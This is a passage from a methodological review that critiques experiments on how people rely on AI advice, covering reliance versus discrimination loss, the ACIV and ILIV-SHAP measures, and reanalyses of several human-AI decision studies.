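This explanation is doubtful because participants saw the same number next to every review, so it couldn't show them which answers were wrong. Lai and Tan also found that falsely describing the AI as 50% accurate led to better decisions than saying nothing about its accuracy. People seem to have responded more to seeing a statement about accuracy than to its content.

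The difference is also small. The two groups' accuracy differed by 2.1 points, so if their reliance losses were about equal, their discrimination losses can differ by only about 2 points. Some evidence suggests that the difference is real, because people who saw the accuracy statement followed right advice significantly more often than wrong advice, while those who saw the heatmap did not. But the same test was significant for people who saw a heatmap of randomly chosen words, which can't have helped them spot errors.

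### Law-school admission questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, wanted to give people a better chance of improving on the AI's answers, so they chose 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Their AI, a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa, answered 65% correctly, and people in a pilot study answered 67% correctly.

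In the main study, five groups of about 100 people each answered the questions. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three also saw short arguments for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for its top two only when its confidence was low. One of the researchers wrote these arguments, because no automated method could produce reasonable ones.

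Every group with AI advice did better than both the AI alone and the unaided people. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 20.1% relative to the unaided group. Adding the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy further. The arguments tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues interpreted as over-reliance.

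Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than the rational agent would have. But the mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rm, was very close to R in every condition, so following the AI too often caused very little loss. Most of the recoverable loss was discrimination loss, and the lower bound gave the same ranking. The arguments did not significantly reduce either loss.

However, some features of the analysis would make reliance loss look small in any case. With four possible answers, the human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and following the AI then does not reduce accuracy. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will disagree on about 53 of every 100 answers. Only the AI will be right on 21.5 of these, only the human on 23.5, and neither on 7.7. Under the upper bound, reliance loss is then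 zero at any reliance level between 41% and 55%.

The published procedure for calculating Rm may also hide over-reliance, because it lets the agent use up surplus acceptances on agreed cases. If the analysis code does the same, people who over-rely will show almost no reliance loss in any experiment with enough agreed cases. Guo and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can check whether it does.

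The lower bound doesn't settle the matter. The four groups with AI advice gave about 8,000 answers, but all to the same 20 questions. Guo and colleagues describe splitting the data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets would then contain every question, so an agent that had memorised the answers from one set would also do well on the other. A stricter test would hold out whole questions, but 20 questions are too few for that.

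The large discrimination loss therefore probably includes some information loss. It may also include mistakes that have little to do with judging the AI. Bansal and colleagues note that people who rightly distrusted the AI's answer still had to solve the question themselves. Someone who rejects a wrong answer and then picks another wrong one needs more help with the question than with judging the AI.

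The result also depends on the human and the AI being about equally accurate. If an AI answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly, people could add at most 5 percentage points to its accuracy, and the experiment would look much more like the one on hotel reviews.

### Predictions of re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested whether the timing of an AI's advice matters. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, 531 laypeople read short descriptions of offenders, drawn from a sample of 3,523 Pennsylvania profiles, and predicted whether each offender would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction with the description. The other group made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Both groups learned the true outcomes for the first 14 offenders but saw the AI's predictions only after that, so they couldn't use the feedback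 to learn when the AI was right.

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people who judged first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. They suggest that judging first helps people follow the AI at a more appropriate rate, but doesn't help them choose the right cases in which to follow it.

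This could partly be an artefact of the missing first judgements. The people who judged first gave their own, while those who saw the AI immediately need a substitute, which makes people seem more reliant than they are. Even if both groups behaved identically, the group that saw the AI immediately could have a higher measured reliance level. (Guo and colleagues use the same notation for both groups and don't specify whether they matched the people who judged first with their own first judgements.)

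The groups also had different benchmarks and baselines, which complicates the comparison because Guo and colleagues report each loss as a fraction of the gap between a group's benchmark and its baseline. The timing of the advice can't change how accurate the AI is, so the groups may have seen different offenders.

It is also unclear whether the finding holds under the lower bound. In the appendix, Guo and colleagues write that seeing the AI's prediction immediately can improve reliance loss, the opposite of their main result. They also write that the appendix confirms all of their conclusions, so the statement about reliance loss may be a slip.

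Participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer for each offender. Guo and colleagues score both as one minus the squared error and conclude that people are better at giving probabilities. But this score gives partial credit for probabilities. Someone who correctly believes the chance of re-arrest is 60% will score 0.60 on average by answering yes, and 0.76 by reporting 60%. Since the same belief scores more as a probability than as a yes-or-no answer, the higher scores for probabilities don't show better judgement.

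It is more useful to compare scores within each format. With AI advice, people's probabilities scored higher than the unaided human predictions, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. We might expect this if the advice often moved people's estimates without moving them across 50%. But the formal description of the task treats the unaided prediction as a yes-or-no answer in both formats. If the calculation did so too, partial credit could explain some of this difference as well.

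### Deepfake videos

In their 2025 paper on information complementarities, Guo and colleagues used data from an experiment by Groh and colleagues (2022). Participants estimated how likely a video was to be a deepfake, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Guo and colleagues report 5,524 participants, but *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports 9,492 for this part of the experiment.

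The recorded signals were the three sets of estimates (human, AI and team) and seven features that researchers had labelled by hand, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value of all these signals combined. The unaided human estimates contained about 15%, and the team's final estimates about 30%.

These percentages measure what a rational agent could learn from the estimates, so they don't penalise people for being consistently overconfident or underconfident. The AI's advice roughly doubled the information in people's estimates, but more than half of the information available from the AI was still missing. Some of this loss may come from pooling everyone's estimates. If one participant says 70% when they are nearly certain and another says it when they are guessing, an agent who doesn't know which of them gave the estimate will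 learn less from it than one who does.

*Diverse Misinformation* reports that people were 66% accurate on their own, the AI was 65% accurate, and people with the AI were 73% accurate. It seems odd that an AI about as accurate as people would provide over four times as much information.

One possible explanation is that the AI was more than 65% accurate on the videos in the experiment, since that figure comes from a separate set of 4,000 videos, as Guo and colleagues mention in their 2024 workshop paper. Another is overfitting. The AI gives each video one fixed percentage, while people give many different ones. If few videos share the same AI percentage, it nearly identifies the video, and an agent who knows the joint distribution can use it to look up the answer, which would inflate the AI's information value.

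Guo and colleagues also calculated how much each feature would add to each set of estimates. In the workshop paper, a flickering face added more to the human estimates than any other feature, and less to the AI's. People therefore missed useful information that the AI's predictions already contained. In the 2025 paper, the presence of a person with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to the human estimates, which suggests that people used this feature more than the AI did. Guo and colleagues warn that the label is subjective and doesn't support causal conclusions. The feature may also be informative only because of which videos in the dataset happened to be fake.

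Seeing the AI's predictions hardly changed what the features could add to people's estimates, apart from a slight improvement for the flickering face. Guo and colleagues take this as confirmation that people rely on the AI's predictions without processing the information in them. But people who copied the predictions would have had all of the AI's information, including what it got from flickering faces, and the team's share would be 65% rather than 30%. The result fits better with people giving the AI too little weight, or giving it weight on the wrong videos. We can't tell which from information values alone, because they don't separate reliance loss from discrimination loss.

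### Chest X-rays

The X-ray analysis in the same paper compares the five heart-problem models with radiologists' written reports from a Boston hospital. The correct answers came from two blood tests. Guo and colleagues trained the models on 12,228 images and tested them on another 12,229. DenseNet, Inception v3, ResNet and SwinTransformer had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.78. VisionTransformer had a slightly higher information value than the other four models.

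Each model added at least 20% of the total available information value to what the reports already contained. The reports also added information to every model, so combining a model with the reports could in principle outperform either alone.

The comparison probably favours the models. A rule-based program reduced each report to one of three labels (positive, negative or uncertain), which discards most of what the radiologist wrote. The models were also trained to predict these particular blood test results, while the radiologists wrote their reports for general clinical use. A fuller reading of the reports might show that they contain more information the models lack, and that the radiologists missed less.

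The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Guo and colleagues calculated the information value of the X-ray data in three ways and got 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. The highest estimate is over 40% larger than the lowest, whereas the five models differ only slightly.

None of these radiologists saw a model's prediction, so the data can show only what a team could gain. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did see an AI's predictions, but on average gained almost nothing from them.

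## Do teams improve when the AI is chosen or explained by the information it adds?

Guo and colleagues, in their paper on information complementarities, suggest two ways to help people get more out of an AI's predictions. One is to choose the model with the highest ACIV, meaning the one whose predictions add the most information to what people's own decisions already contain. The other is a new kind of explanation, ILIV-SHAP, which shows how much a particular prediction adds. Another version of the paper, *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025), reports that both worked in an experiment on house prices, but the detailed results are more mixed. ILIV-SHAP helped with one model and seems to have done harm with the other. Without ILIV-SHAP, the model with the higher ACIV was no better.

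### How ILIV-SHAP works

SHAP is a common method for explaining a single prediction. It uses the Shapley value to share out the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. The method adds the features one at a time, and at each step it calculates g, the model's average prediction given the features added so far:

SHAP score of a feature = average over all orders of [g after adding the feature − g before adding it]

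ILIV-SHAP shares out ILIV, the value that one reading of a signal adds to the person's decisions:

ILIV-SHAP score of a feature = average over all orders of [ILIV of g after adding the feature − ILIV of g before adding it]

Here the rational agent sees the person's decision and believes the AI predicted g. The ILIV is often negative at first, because g is still far from the AI's real prediction and misleads the agent.

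Suppose an AI predicts a 70% chance that a defendant will be re-arrested, compared with its average prediction of 40%. It uses only the defendant's age and number of prior arrests. Each forecast scores 100 points minus 100 times its squared error. The AI is well calibrated, so 70% of the defendants with this prediction are re-arrested. The person's judgement adds no information to the AI's prediction. Using the person's judgement alone, the agent would forecast 60%, which scores 1 point less on average than forecasting 70%.

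| Features added | g | Points lost compared with 70% | ILIV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 9 | −8 |
| Age | 50% | 4 | −3 |
| Prior arrests | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 70% | 0 | +1 |

SHAP attributes 20 percentage points to prior arrests and 10 to age. With ILIV-SHAP, prior arrests add 8 points to the ILIV if they come first and 4 if they come second, so their score is the average, 6. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 3. Together, the two features raise the ILIV from −8 to +1, so the AI's prediction adds 1 point to what the person already knows.

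The two methods can give very different results. Guo and colleagues show this with a model they trained to predict re-arrest from defendants' records. For one defendant, having a single prior charge lowered the model's prediction by 13.9 percentage points, the second-largest effect of any feature. Yet its ILIV-SHAP score was only about 0.007, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. A feature can have a large effect on the model's prediction but add little value if it moves g past the final prediction. For example, if the final prediction is 40%, moving g from 47% to 33% leaves the agent just as far off.

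However, ILIV-SHAP is less specific to the person than its purpose suggests. In the re-arrest example, if people's judgements carried no information, the agent would estimate 40% without the AI. The prediction would then add 9 points instead of 1, but the two features would still score 6 and 3. Their scores don't change because the payoff from the person's decision alone appears in both ILIV terms of the formula and cancels out.

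When the person's decisions add information to the AI's prediction, the agent combines the two, so those decisions can still affect the scores. But the agent receives only the number g, not which features produced it. Two features that move g in the same way therefore get the same score, even if people already use one and overlook the other. So although the total shows whether a prediction contains something new for the person, the individual scores can't show which features the person has missed.

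In their 2024 workshop paper, Guo and colleagues proposed explanations that draw attention to signals that would add a lot to human decisions but little to the AI's predictions, because the AI has already used them. A flickering face in the deepfake videos would be one such signal. Finding such signals requires comparing each feature's value for the person with its value for the AI, which ILIV-SHAP doesn't do.

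### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues preregistered an experiment in which 421 participants estimated the price of each of 12 houses twice, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Each participant saw estimates from only one of two AI models, which were equally accurate but differed in ACIV. The AI's estimates came with no explanation, with SHAP, or with both SHAP and ILIV-SHAP.

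The researchers measured how much the AI reduced participants' absolute percentage error. For example, someone who first values a $200,000 house at $160,000 and then revises it to $180,000 reduces their error by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 10%. The table gives the average reduction in each group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | High-ACIV model | Low-ACIV model |
| --- | --- | --- |
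| No explanation | 5.96 (5.50 to 6.42) | 6.33 (5.90 to 6.76) |
| SHAP | 5.88 (5.47 to 6.28) | 6.22 (5.71 to 6.72) |
| SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 (6.50 to 7.38) | 5.31 (4.80 to 5.83) |

With the high-ACIV model, adding ILIV-SHAP reduced error by 1.06 points compared with SHAP alone (p = 0.002) and by 0.98 points compared with no explanation (p = 0.010). These p-values are corrected for four comparisons. SHAP alone made hardly any difference with either model.

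With the low-ACIV model, the group that saw ILIV-SHAP improved by 0.91 points less than the SHAP group and 1.02 points less than the group without an explanation. Guo and colleagues don't test these differences. Applying their method to the published averages and standard deviations gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01 after the same correction, so the evidence that ILIV-SHAP hurt with this model is only somewhat weaker than the evidence that it helped with the other.

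ILIV-SHAP reliably reduced error more than SHAP only for the high-ACIV model, although the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of Guo and colleagues' paper makes the claim without that restriction. Across both models, error fell by an average of 6.14 points with ILIV-SHAP, 6.03 with SHAP and 6.15 with no explanation.

The other claim, that people improve more with a high-ACIV model, has even less support. Overall, error fell by 6.25 points with the high-ACIV model and by 5.96 with the low-ACIV one, a difference that is not significant (p = 0.555). This small advantage comes entirely from the people who saw ILIV-SHAP. Among everyone else, error fell slightly more with the low-ACIV model, by 6.28 points compared with 5.92. The claim that ACIV can identify which model will best complement people appears in the abstract of the 2025 version but not in the ICLR abstract.

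This is a disappointing result for ACIV as a way of choosing models, but it doesn't contradict the theory, because a higher misuse penalty can cancel the extra value of the better model.

### How far to trust the differences

The confidence intervals are too narrow because Guo and colleagues treat all 5,052 judgements as independent. Each participant made 12 of them, and judgements by the same person usually resemble one another. If the correlation between one person's judgements were just 0.1, the standard errors would be about 45% larger. With the high-ACIV model, the corrected p-value would then be about 0.07 for ILIV-SHAP's advantage over SHAP and about 0.15 for its advantage over no explanation.

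The difference between the two models would still be statistically significant after this adjustment. Compared with SHAP, ILIV-SHAP raised the improvement by 1.06 points with one model and lowered it by 0.91 with the other, a difference of about 2 points. Assuming the same correlation of 0.1, the p-value for this difference would be about 0.004, though nobody planned this test in advance. So the evidence that ILIV-SHAP's effect depends on the model is stronger than the evidence that it helps with either one.

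Two of the published statistics also seem hard to reconcile. In every group, a quarter of the final estimates differed from the person's first estimate by at least 48% of the house's price. Such large revisions should usually change the error by tens of percentage points, unless people mostly jumped from well below the true price to about as far above it. Yet the standard deviation of the change in error is only about 7 points. Perhaps the researchers calculated the two quantities differently. But if the real standard deviation were three times as large, none of the differences between groups would be significant.

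### Why the explanation might help with one model and hurt with the other

The extra display alone can't explain the benefit, because people with the low-ACIV model also saw it and did worse. It also didn't make people work noticeably longer. People using the high-ACIV model took 23.3 minutes on average with ILIV-SHAP and 21.3 with SHAP, while those using the low-ACIV model took 22.2 and 23.1 minutes, respectively.

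One possible explanation is that ILIV-SHAP showed people how much attention each estimate deserved. They may have learned when to follow the high-ACIV model, but concluded that the low-ACIV model added little and ignored it, although it would still have improved their estimates. An AI with a low ACIV can still help people who don't know their own biases. Suppose someone always values houses 20% too low. The agent can correct this bias without any AI, so an AI that only corrects the bias has an ACIV of zero, even though the person would benefit a lot from following it.

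Data on how closely people followed the AI don't support this account. With the low-ACIV model, final estimates differed from the AI's by an average of 20.6% of the house's price with ILIV-SHAP and 20.3% with SHAP, so people followed the AI about as closely with either explanation. With the high-ACIV model, the average difference was 30.3% with ILIV-SHAP and 21.1% with SHAP. But three-quarters of the estimates in the ILIV-SHAP group differed by 25.3% or less, so a few extreme answers must have produced most of that increase. These averages also can't show whether people followed the AI on the right houses, which is what this kind of explanation should help with most.

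It is also unclear which part of ILIV-SHAP matters. If people benefited from seeing the total value of the AI's estimate, that one number might have worked as well as a score for every feature. Testing this would require another group that saw only the total.

Guo and colleagues disguised the features of the houses to create complementary information. This was a sensible way to give the two models different ACIVs, but the experiment therefore can't show how often AI models have such information in practice. People who understand the features might also use an explanation differently. For example, an estate agent who learns that a model's estimate depends mostly on the roof can inspect the roof.

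### Does ACIV predict improvement in other tasks?

As a further check, Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021). The data cover 1,088 people and four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, naming the city in a photograph, detecting sarcasm in a Reddit post, and judging from census details whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The tasks had 32 items each, with two possible answers per item. Participants marked their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice, and could then change their answer.

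Guo and colleagues conclude that the ACIV of the advice predicts how much people improve. In the table, error is the mean squared error of people's answers. The last column, calculated from Vodrahalli and colleagues' figures, gives the accuracy of the advice minus the accuracy of people without it.

| Task | ACIV | Error alone | Error with advice | Reduction in error | Accuracy gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
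| Art | 0.1772 | 0.2430 | 0.1847 | 0.0583 | 10.9 |
| Sarcasm | 0.1625 | 0.2137 | 0.1767 | 0.0370 | 6.0 |
| Census | 0.1147 | 0.1997 | 0.1861 | 0.0136 | 3.0 |
| Cities | 0.0919 | 0.1955 | 0.1615 | 0.0340 | 8.4 |

The tasks' ranking by ACIV only partly matches their ranking by improvement. The cities task has the lowest ACIV, but people improved two and a half times as much on it as on the census task. Of the 24 possible rankings of four tasks, 4 match the ranking by improvement at least this closely, so a random ranking would do as well one time in six.

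The accuracy gap predicts the improvements at least as well as ACIV does. It also puts one pair of tasks in the wrong order, but these are cities and sarcasm, where the improvements are almost equal. Four tasks are too few to separate the two measures, so this comparison doesn't show that ACIV is useless. But a researcher wouldn't have needed ACIV to predict these improvements.

The two quantities that Guo and colleagues compare also have different baselines. ACIV is measured from the best possible reading of people's answers, while the improvement is measured from the answers themselves. Suppose someone always reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Their mean squared error is 0.25, the same as if they reported 50% every time. An agent who knew they were overconfident would replace each 90% with 70%, which lowers the error to 0.21. If the advice only led this person to report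 lower confidence, their error could fall by 0.04 even though the advice had an ACIV of zero.

Overfitting may have inflated the ACIVs too. An ACIV of 0.177 on the art task means that an agent who saw both the advice and a person's answer would have a squared error of at most 0.073, since even an agent without any information can get 0.25. It would have to be right at least 85% of the time, but the advice was right only 76.6% of the time, and people alone 65.7%. The two may complement each other very well, but each of the 32 paintings had just three possible versions of the advice, so the exact number given as advice could often identify the painting, as it may have done with the deepfake videos.

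Guo and colleagues describe the advice as the output of a classifier, but Vodrahalli and colleagues produced it by averaging the answers of about 50 people and randomly shifting some of these averages towards or away from the correct answer. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from people. The size of Guo and colleagues' sample suggests that it includes both groups.

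The label on the advice's source affected how much people improved. On the art task, accuracy rose by 11.8 points when people thought the advice came from an AI and by 7.1 when they thought it came from other people. The advice was equally informative in both cases, but people were more likely to change their answers when they believed its source was good at the task.

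## Can the split tell us what to fix?

Guo and colleagues separated reliance loss from discrimination loss partly to help researchers choose what to improve. They suggest in their 2024 paper that someone who follows an AI too often or too rarely may misjudge its overall accuracy, so telling them how it did on past cases could help. Someone who follows it on the wrong cases needs help recognizing when to follow it. That could mean better incentives, an interface that makes people think before they accept advice, or explanations that show when the AI tends to be right instead of how it reached its answer. They warn that adjusting people's general trust in the AI may not be enough on the law-school questions, where discrimination loss was much larger than reliance loss.

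But the remedies don't match the losses one-to-one. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy is supposed to help with reliance, yet on the hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy went with about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap, and a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also list better information about the AI's accuracy as a remedy for discrimination loss when people misjudge the AI's chance of being right. For people who misjudge their own chances, they suggest information about how well humans do on the task. They concede that the distinction is most useful when one loss is much larger than the other, and that in practice acting on one will probably change the other too.

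### Why the "appropriate" level can be the wrong target

In the running example, acting on reliance loss can make the person worse off. This person follows the AI on 70% of disagreements, regardless of whether its confidence is high or low. If they keep that habit and change only their reliance level, γ, their score is:

54 + 20 × (0.2 + 0.6γ) + 20 × (0.7 − 0.4γ) = 72 + 4γ

The score rises with every increase in γ. Yet the appropriate reliance level is 50%, so by definition this person over-relies on the AI, with a reliance loss of 3.2 points. If a trainer persuaded them to follow the AI on only 50% of disagreements, their reliance loss would disappear, but their discrimination loss would rise from 6.0 to 10.0 points and their score would fall from 74.8 to 74. If the trainer persuaded them to follow it on every disagreement, their score would rise to 76, even though their reliance loss would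 rise to 8.0 points.

The 50% level is that of a rational agent who accepts every high-confidence recommendation and no others. To gain the 3.2 points, the person would have to give up 8 low-confidence acceptances and keep all 14 high-confidence ones, which would bring their score to 78. They would need to tell the two kinds of case apart, which they don't do now. If they simply follow the AI less, they give up about 4 acceptances of each kind, gaining 1.6 points on the low-confidence cases and losing 2.4 on the high-confidence ones.

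Reliance loss is still useful because it measures the loss that would remain if the person followed the AI as often as they do now but chose the best possible cases for doing so. Here, better choices alone could bring the score to 80.8, and only the last 3.2 points would require following the AI less often. If a study finds almost no reliance loss, better choices alone could recover nearly all of the loss.

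We could also divide the loss in the opposite order, by correcting the rate first. Without telling the cases apart, this person can score at most 76, so they lose 1.2 points by following the AI too rarely. The other 8.0 points come from not telling the cases apart. Both divisions add up to 9.2, but they differ in the size and even the direction of the error in the rate. The second division is the relevant one for a remedy that changes only how often people follow the AI.

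### The best rate depends on the person

Signal detection theory, the mathematical study of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why the target changes. It describes a decision-maker by sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, and response bias, the tendency to favour one answer over the other (Lynn and Barrett, 2014, *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*). The best bias depends on sensitivity, as well as on how common each kind of case is and how harmful each kind of error is.

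Suppose the person in the running example does try to use the confidence report, but sometimes misreads it. If they misread 20% of the reports and follow the AI only when its confidence looks high, they score 80, which is better than always following the AI. If they misread 45%, the same strategy scores 75. They should then follow the AI every time, because even when its confidence looks low to them, it is right slightly more often than they are. The two strategies score the same when the person misreads 40% of the reports.

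For evidence that comes in finer grades, *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, uses this formula:

best criterion = ln(β) / d′

Here d′ is sensitivity, and a negative criterion means the person accepts recommendations readily. If both errors are equally bad, β is the number of cases to reject divided by the number to accept. The AI in the running example is wrong on 18 disagreements and right on 22, so β is 0.82 and its logarithm is −0.20. If the evidence is normally distributed, as the theory usually assumes, someone with a d′ of 1 should accept 59% of the recommendations that contradict their own judgment. The best rate rises to 66% at a d′ of 0.5, 79% at 0.25, and 100% at zero.

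People seem reluctant to go to such extremes. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015) gives the example of a memory test in which 70% of the items are old. Someone who can't tell old items from new ones should answer "old" every time and be right 70% of the time. In an earlier experiment described in the paper, no participant shifted far enough towards the more common answer to maximise their accuracy. In the paper's own experiments, participants had to recognise computer-generated people who looked so alike that they could barely do it. The instructions told them which answer to give when unsure, but they still often made the error they were supposed to avoid. Participants made this error only slightly less often in a version where they had studied nobody beforehand and so had nothing to remember.

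If people treat AI advice in the same way, those who can't tell when it is right will keep overriding it on weak grounds. *Beyond AI advice* applies signal detection theory to ten datasets and finds that when the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements. If the pooled figures came from one person, that person's d′ would be about 0.43, and they would do best by accepting about 87% of the contradicting advice, compared with the 29% that people actually accepted.

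However, pooling hides large differences between datasets. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, *Beyond AI advice* concludes that simply taking more advice would have helped a lot. On a set of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and people's bias was already close to neutral, so they could gain little except by discriminating better.

The paper also tests a remedy that doesn't require anyone to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI each answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. In simulations with the recorded answers, this was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The second person's answer is also a new signal, so some of the improvement may come from a smaller information loss.

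One objection to advising people to follow an AI every time appears in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance. The review argues that people who accept everything from an accurate AI may perform better, but they are merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. This concern is reasonable if the person is there to catch rare, serious failures, but the payoff in the running example gives no credit for that. If oversight matters, the payoff should include it, for instance through a larger penalty for accepting a dangerous error. With one point per correct answer, a person who always follows the AI scores exactly what the AI would score alone, which raises the question of why they are involved.

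### When people beat the benchmark

A participant's score, B, can exceed the R that a researcher calculates, even though Guo and colleagues describe R as an upper bound on any participant's expected performance. This can happen if the participant knows something the researcher didn't record, like the physician who noticed the patient's exhaustion, or has more than two answers to choose from.

One likely source of extra information is the person's own confidence. Suppose the person feels certain of their own answer in the 4 cases where the AI is confident and wrong, but in none of the other disagreements. They keep their answer in those 4 cases and otherwise act like the rational agent, so they score 88. A researcher who recorded only their answers would still calculate an R of 84. Because the person follows the AI on only 16 of the 40 disagreements, the researcher would diagnose under-reliance,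 with a reliance loss of 2.4 points and a discrimination loss of −6.4, even though the person made the best possible use of the information they had.

A researcher who sees the negative number can at least tell that something is missing. If the same person also followed the AI on 10 low-confidence disagreements, they would lose 4 points, score 84 and seem to have no recoverable loss. A small measured loss can therefore mean that someone uses the signals well, or that private knowledge makes up for their mistakes. Asking people how sure they are of their first judgement would remove this particular ambiguity.

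Models of people working with alarms assume that people use the strength of their own evidence. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), the best strategy is to have two thresholds for that evidence. For instance, a baggage screener should need less evidence of their own to search a bag when the alarm sounds than when it stays silent. This screener makes one decision from all of the evidence, rather than forming a judgement first and then choosing between it and the machine's. If an experiment records their first impression only as "search" or "don't search", the computed R leaves out how close the decision was.

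People can also give an answer that neither they nor the AI first proposed. On the four-option law-school questions, the person and the AI would both be wrong about 12% of the time if their errors were independent. An agent who has to choose between their two answers can't score on those questions, but a participant who sees the AI's answer, rejects it and thinks again might. Calculating R for the original task, with all four options available, would fix this, but the gap between R and B would then include failures to solve the question, which have little to do with reliance.

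Thinking again can help even when the advice doesn't. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post about decision-making experiments describes a surgeon who understood a patient's true risk from filling in the model's inputs, not from its prediction. In the running example, someone who rechecked the low-confidence disagreements and corrected 3 of their 6 errors there would score 87 if they otherwise acted like the rational agent. To measure how much of such a gain comes from the advice, an experiment needs a group that answers twice without seeing any advice. Another commenter notes that people at work can often gather more information, which they can't do in a typical test of human against AI accuracy.

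### Answers between two recommendations

Treating a decision as a choice between two recommendations fits worst when the answer is a number. Suppose someone values a house at $200,000, sees an AI's estimate of $240,000 and settles on $230,000. They have moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate, but they didn't submit it, so their reliance level for this house is zero.

Their score can also exceed R just because they averaged the two estimates. If the person and the AI both have a typical error of $20,000 and their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about $14,000. An agent who must pick one estimate and has no sign of which is closer can't get below $20,000.

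One way to extend the split is to replace the reliance level with the weight that a person gives the AI. The weight is 0 if they keep their own estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. Under squared error, if the two estimates are always the same distance apart, the loss from misusing the advice is:

distance² × [ (average weight − average best weight)² + variance of (weight − best weight) ]

The first term is the loss from giving the AI too much or too little weight overall, and the second is the loss from varying the weight wrongly between cases. If the distance varies, the formula still holds if each case counts in proportion to its squared distance.

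Suppose the estimates are always $20,000 apart, and the best weight on the AI is 0.9 for half of the houses and 0.1 for the rest. Someone who always uses a weight of 0.7 has a misuse loss of 80, in squared thousands of dollars. Of this, 16 comes from using a weight that is too high on average, and 64 from not varying it between houses. If they lower their weight to 0.5 for every house, they recover the 16, even though they still can't tell the two groups of houses apart.

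So the problem with the appropriate level doesn't arise here. The average of the best weights is also the best weight for someone who treats every case alike, because a compromise between them lowers squared error. When there are only two possible answers, people can't compromise on a single case, and someone who follows the AI half of the time, whatever the case, rejects its best advice half of the time. A measured error in overall reliance is therefore a better guide to a remedy when people can adjust their answers gradually.

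Written output is harder to fit into either version. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the accept-or-reject view of reliance to studies of models that predict a single label. Someone who asks a language model for a draft report may keep two paragraphs, rewrite a third and check one figure, so neither a reliance level nor a single weight describes what they did.

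### What participants need to know

Even where the split fits the task, it doesn't show why people lose points. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman and colleagues describe four steps at which a decision-maker can fall short of the rational agent. The table applies these steps to the person who follows the AI on 14 disagreements of each kind, and lists a possible remedy for each step.

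| Loss | What may have happened | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior loss | They don't know that low-confidence advice is right only 30% of the time | Tell them, or let them practise with feedback |
| Receiver loss | They overlook or misread the confidence report | Improve the display |
| Updating loss | They know what the report means but combine it badly with their other evidence | Show the combined probability |
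| Optimisation loss | They realise that their own answer is more likely to be right but submit the AI's | Simplify the response form or improve the incentives |

(Optimisation loss is narrower here than in Wu and colleagues' work on charts, where it also covers failures to update beliefs.)

Any of these could produce the same decisions, and therefore the same reliance loss of 3.2 points and discrimination loss of 6.0. Participants may also have misunderstood the task, which can add to all four losses. Hullman and colleagues leave the general problem of measuring each loss to future work, but expect experimenters will often need to ask extra questions. In this example, experimenters could ask participants how often low-confidence advice is right, what was in the last report, and how likely the AI was to be right on that case.

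Hullman and colleagues also argue that researchers can call a loss the participants' error only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know the available decisions, the possible outcomes and how each combination of decision and outcome is scored. They also need either the probability of each outcome given the signals, or enough about the joint distribution of signals and outcomes to calculate it. Researchers should also analyse the decisions with the same payoff they gave participants, unless they asked participants for probabilities under a proper scoring rule.

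Study designers can easily leave out information that participants need. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which an AI predicts flight delays and reports its confidence, but participants don't learn how common delays are. Suppose the AI reports 80% confidence on each of 100 flights. Of the 80 flights it predicts will be on time, 72 are, and of the 20 it predicts will be delayed, 8 are. Its confidence is accurate overall, since 80 of the 100 predictions are right, but its delay predictions are wrong 60% of the time. A participant who trusted the 80% figure would seem to over-rely on the delay predictions, even though they couldn't have known from what they saw that those predictions were less accurate.

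Such gaps are common. Of the 39 studies in Hullman and colleagues' survey, all published between 2018 and 2021, only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition. Another 3 did so in some conditions, 25 did not, and 4 didn't report enough detail to tell. At least 25 of the 39 analysed decisions using a different payoff from the one they gave participants, and 14 paid everyone the same regardless of their answers.

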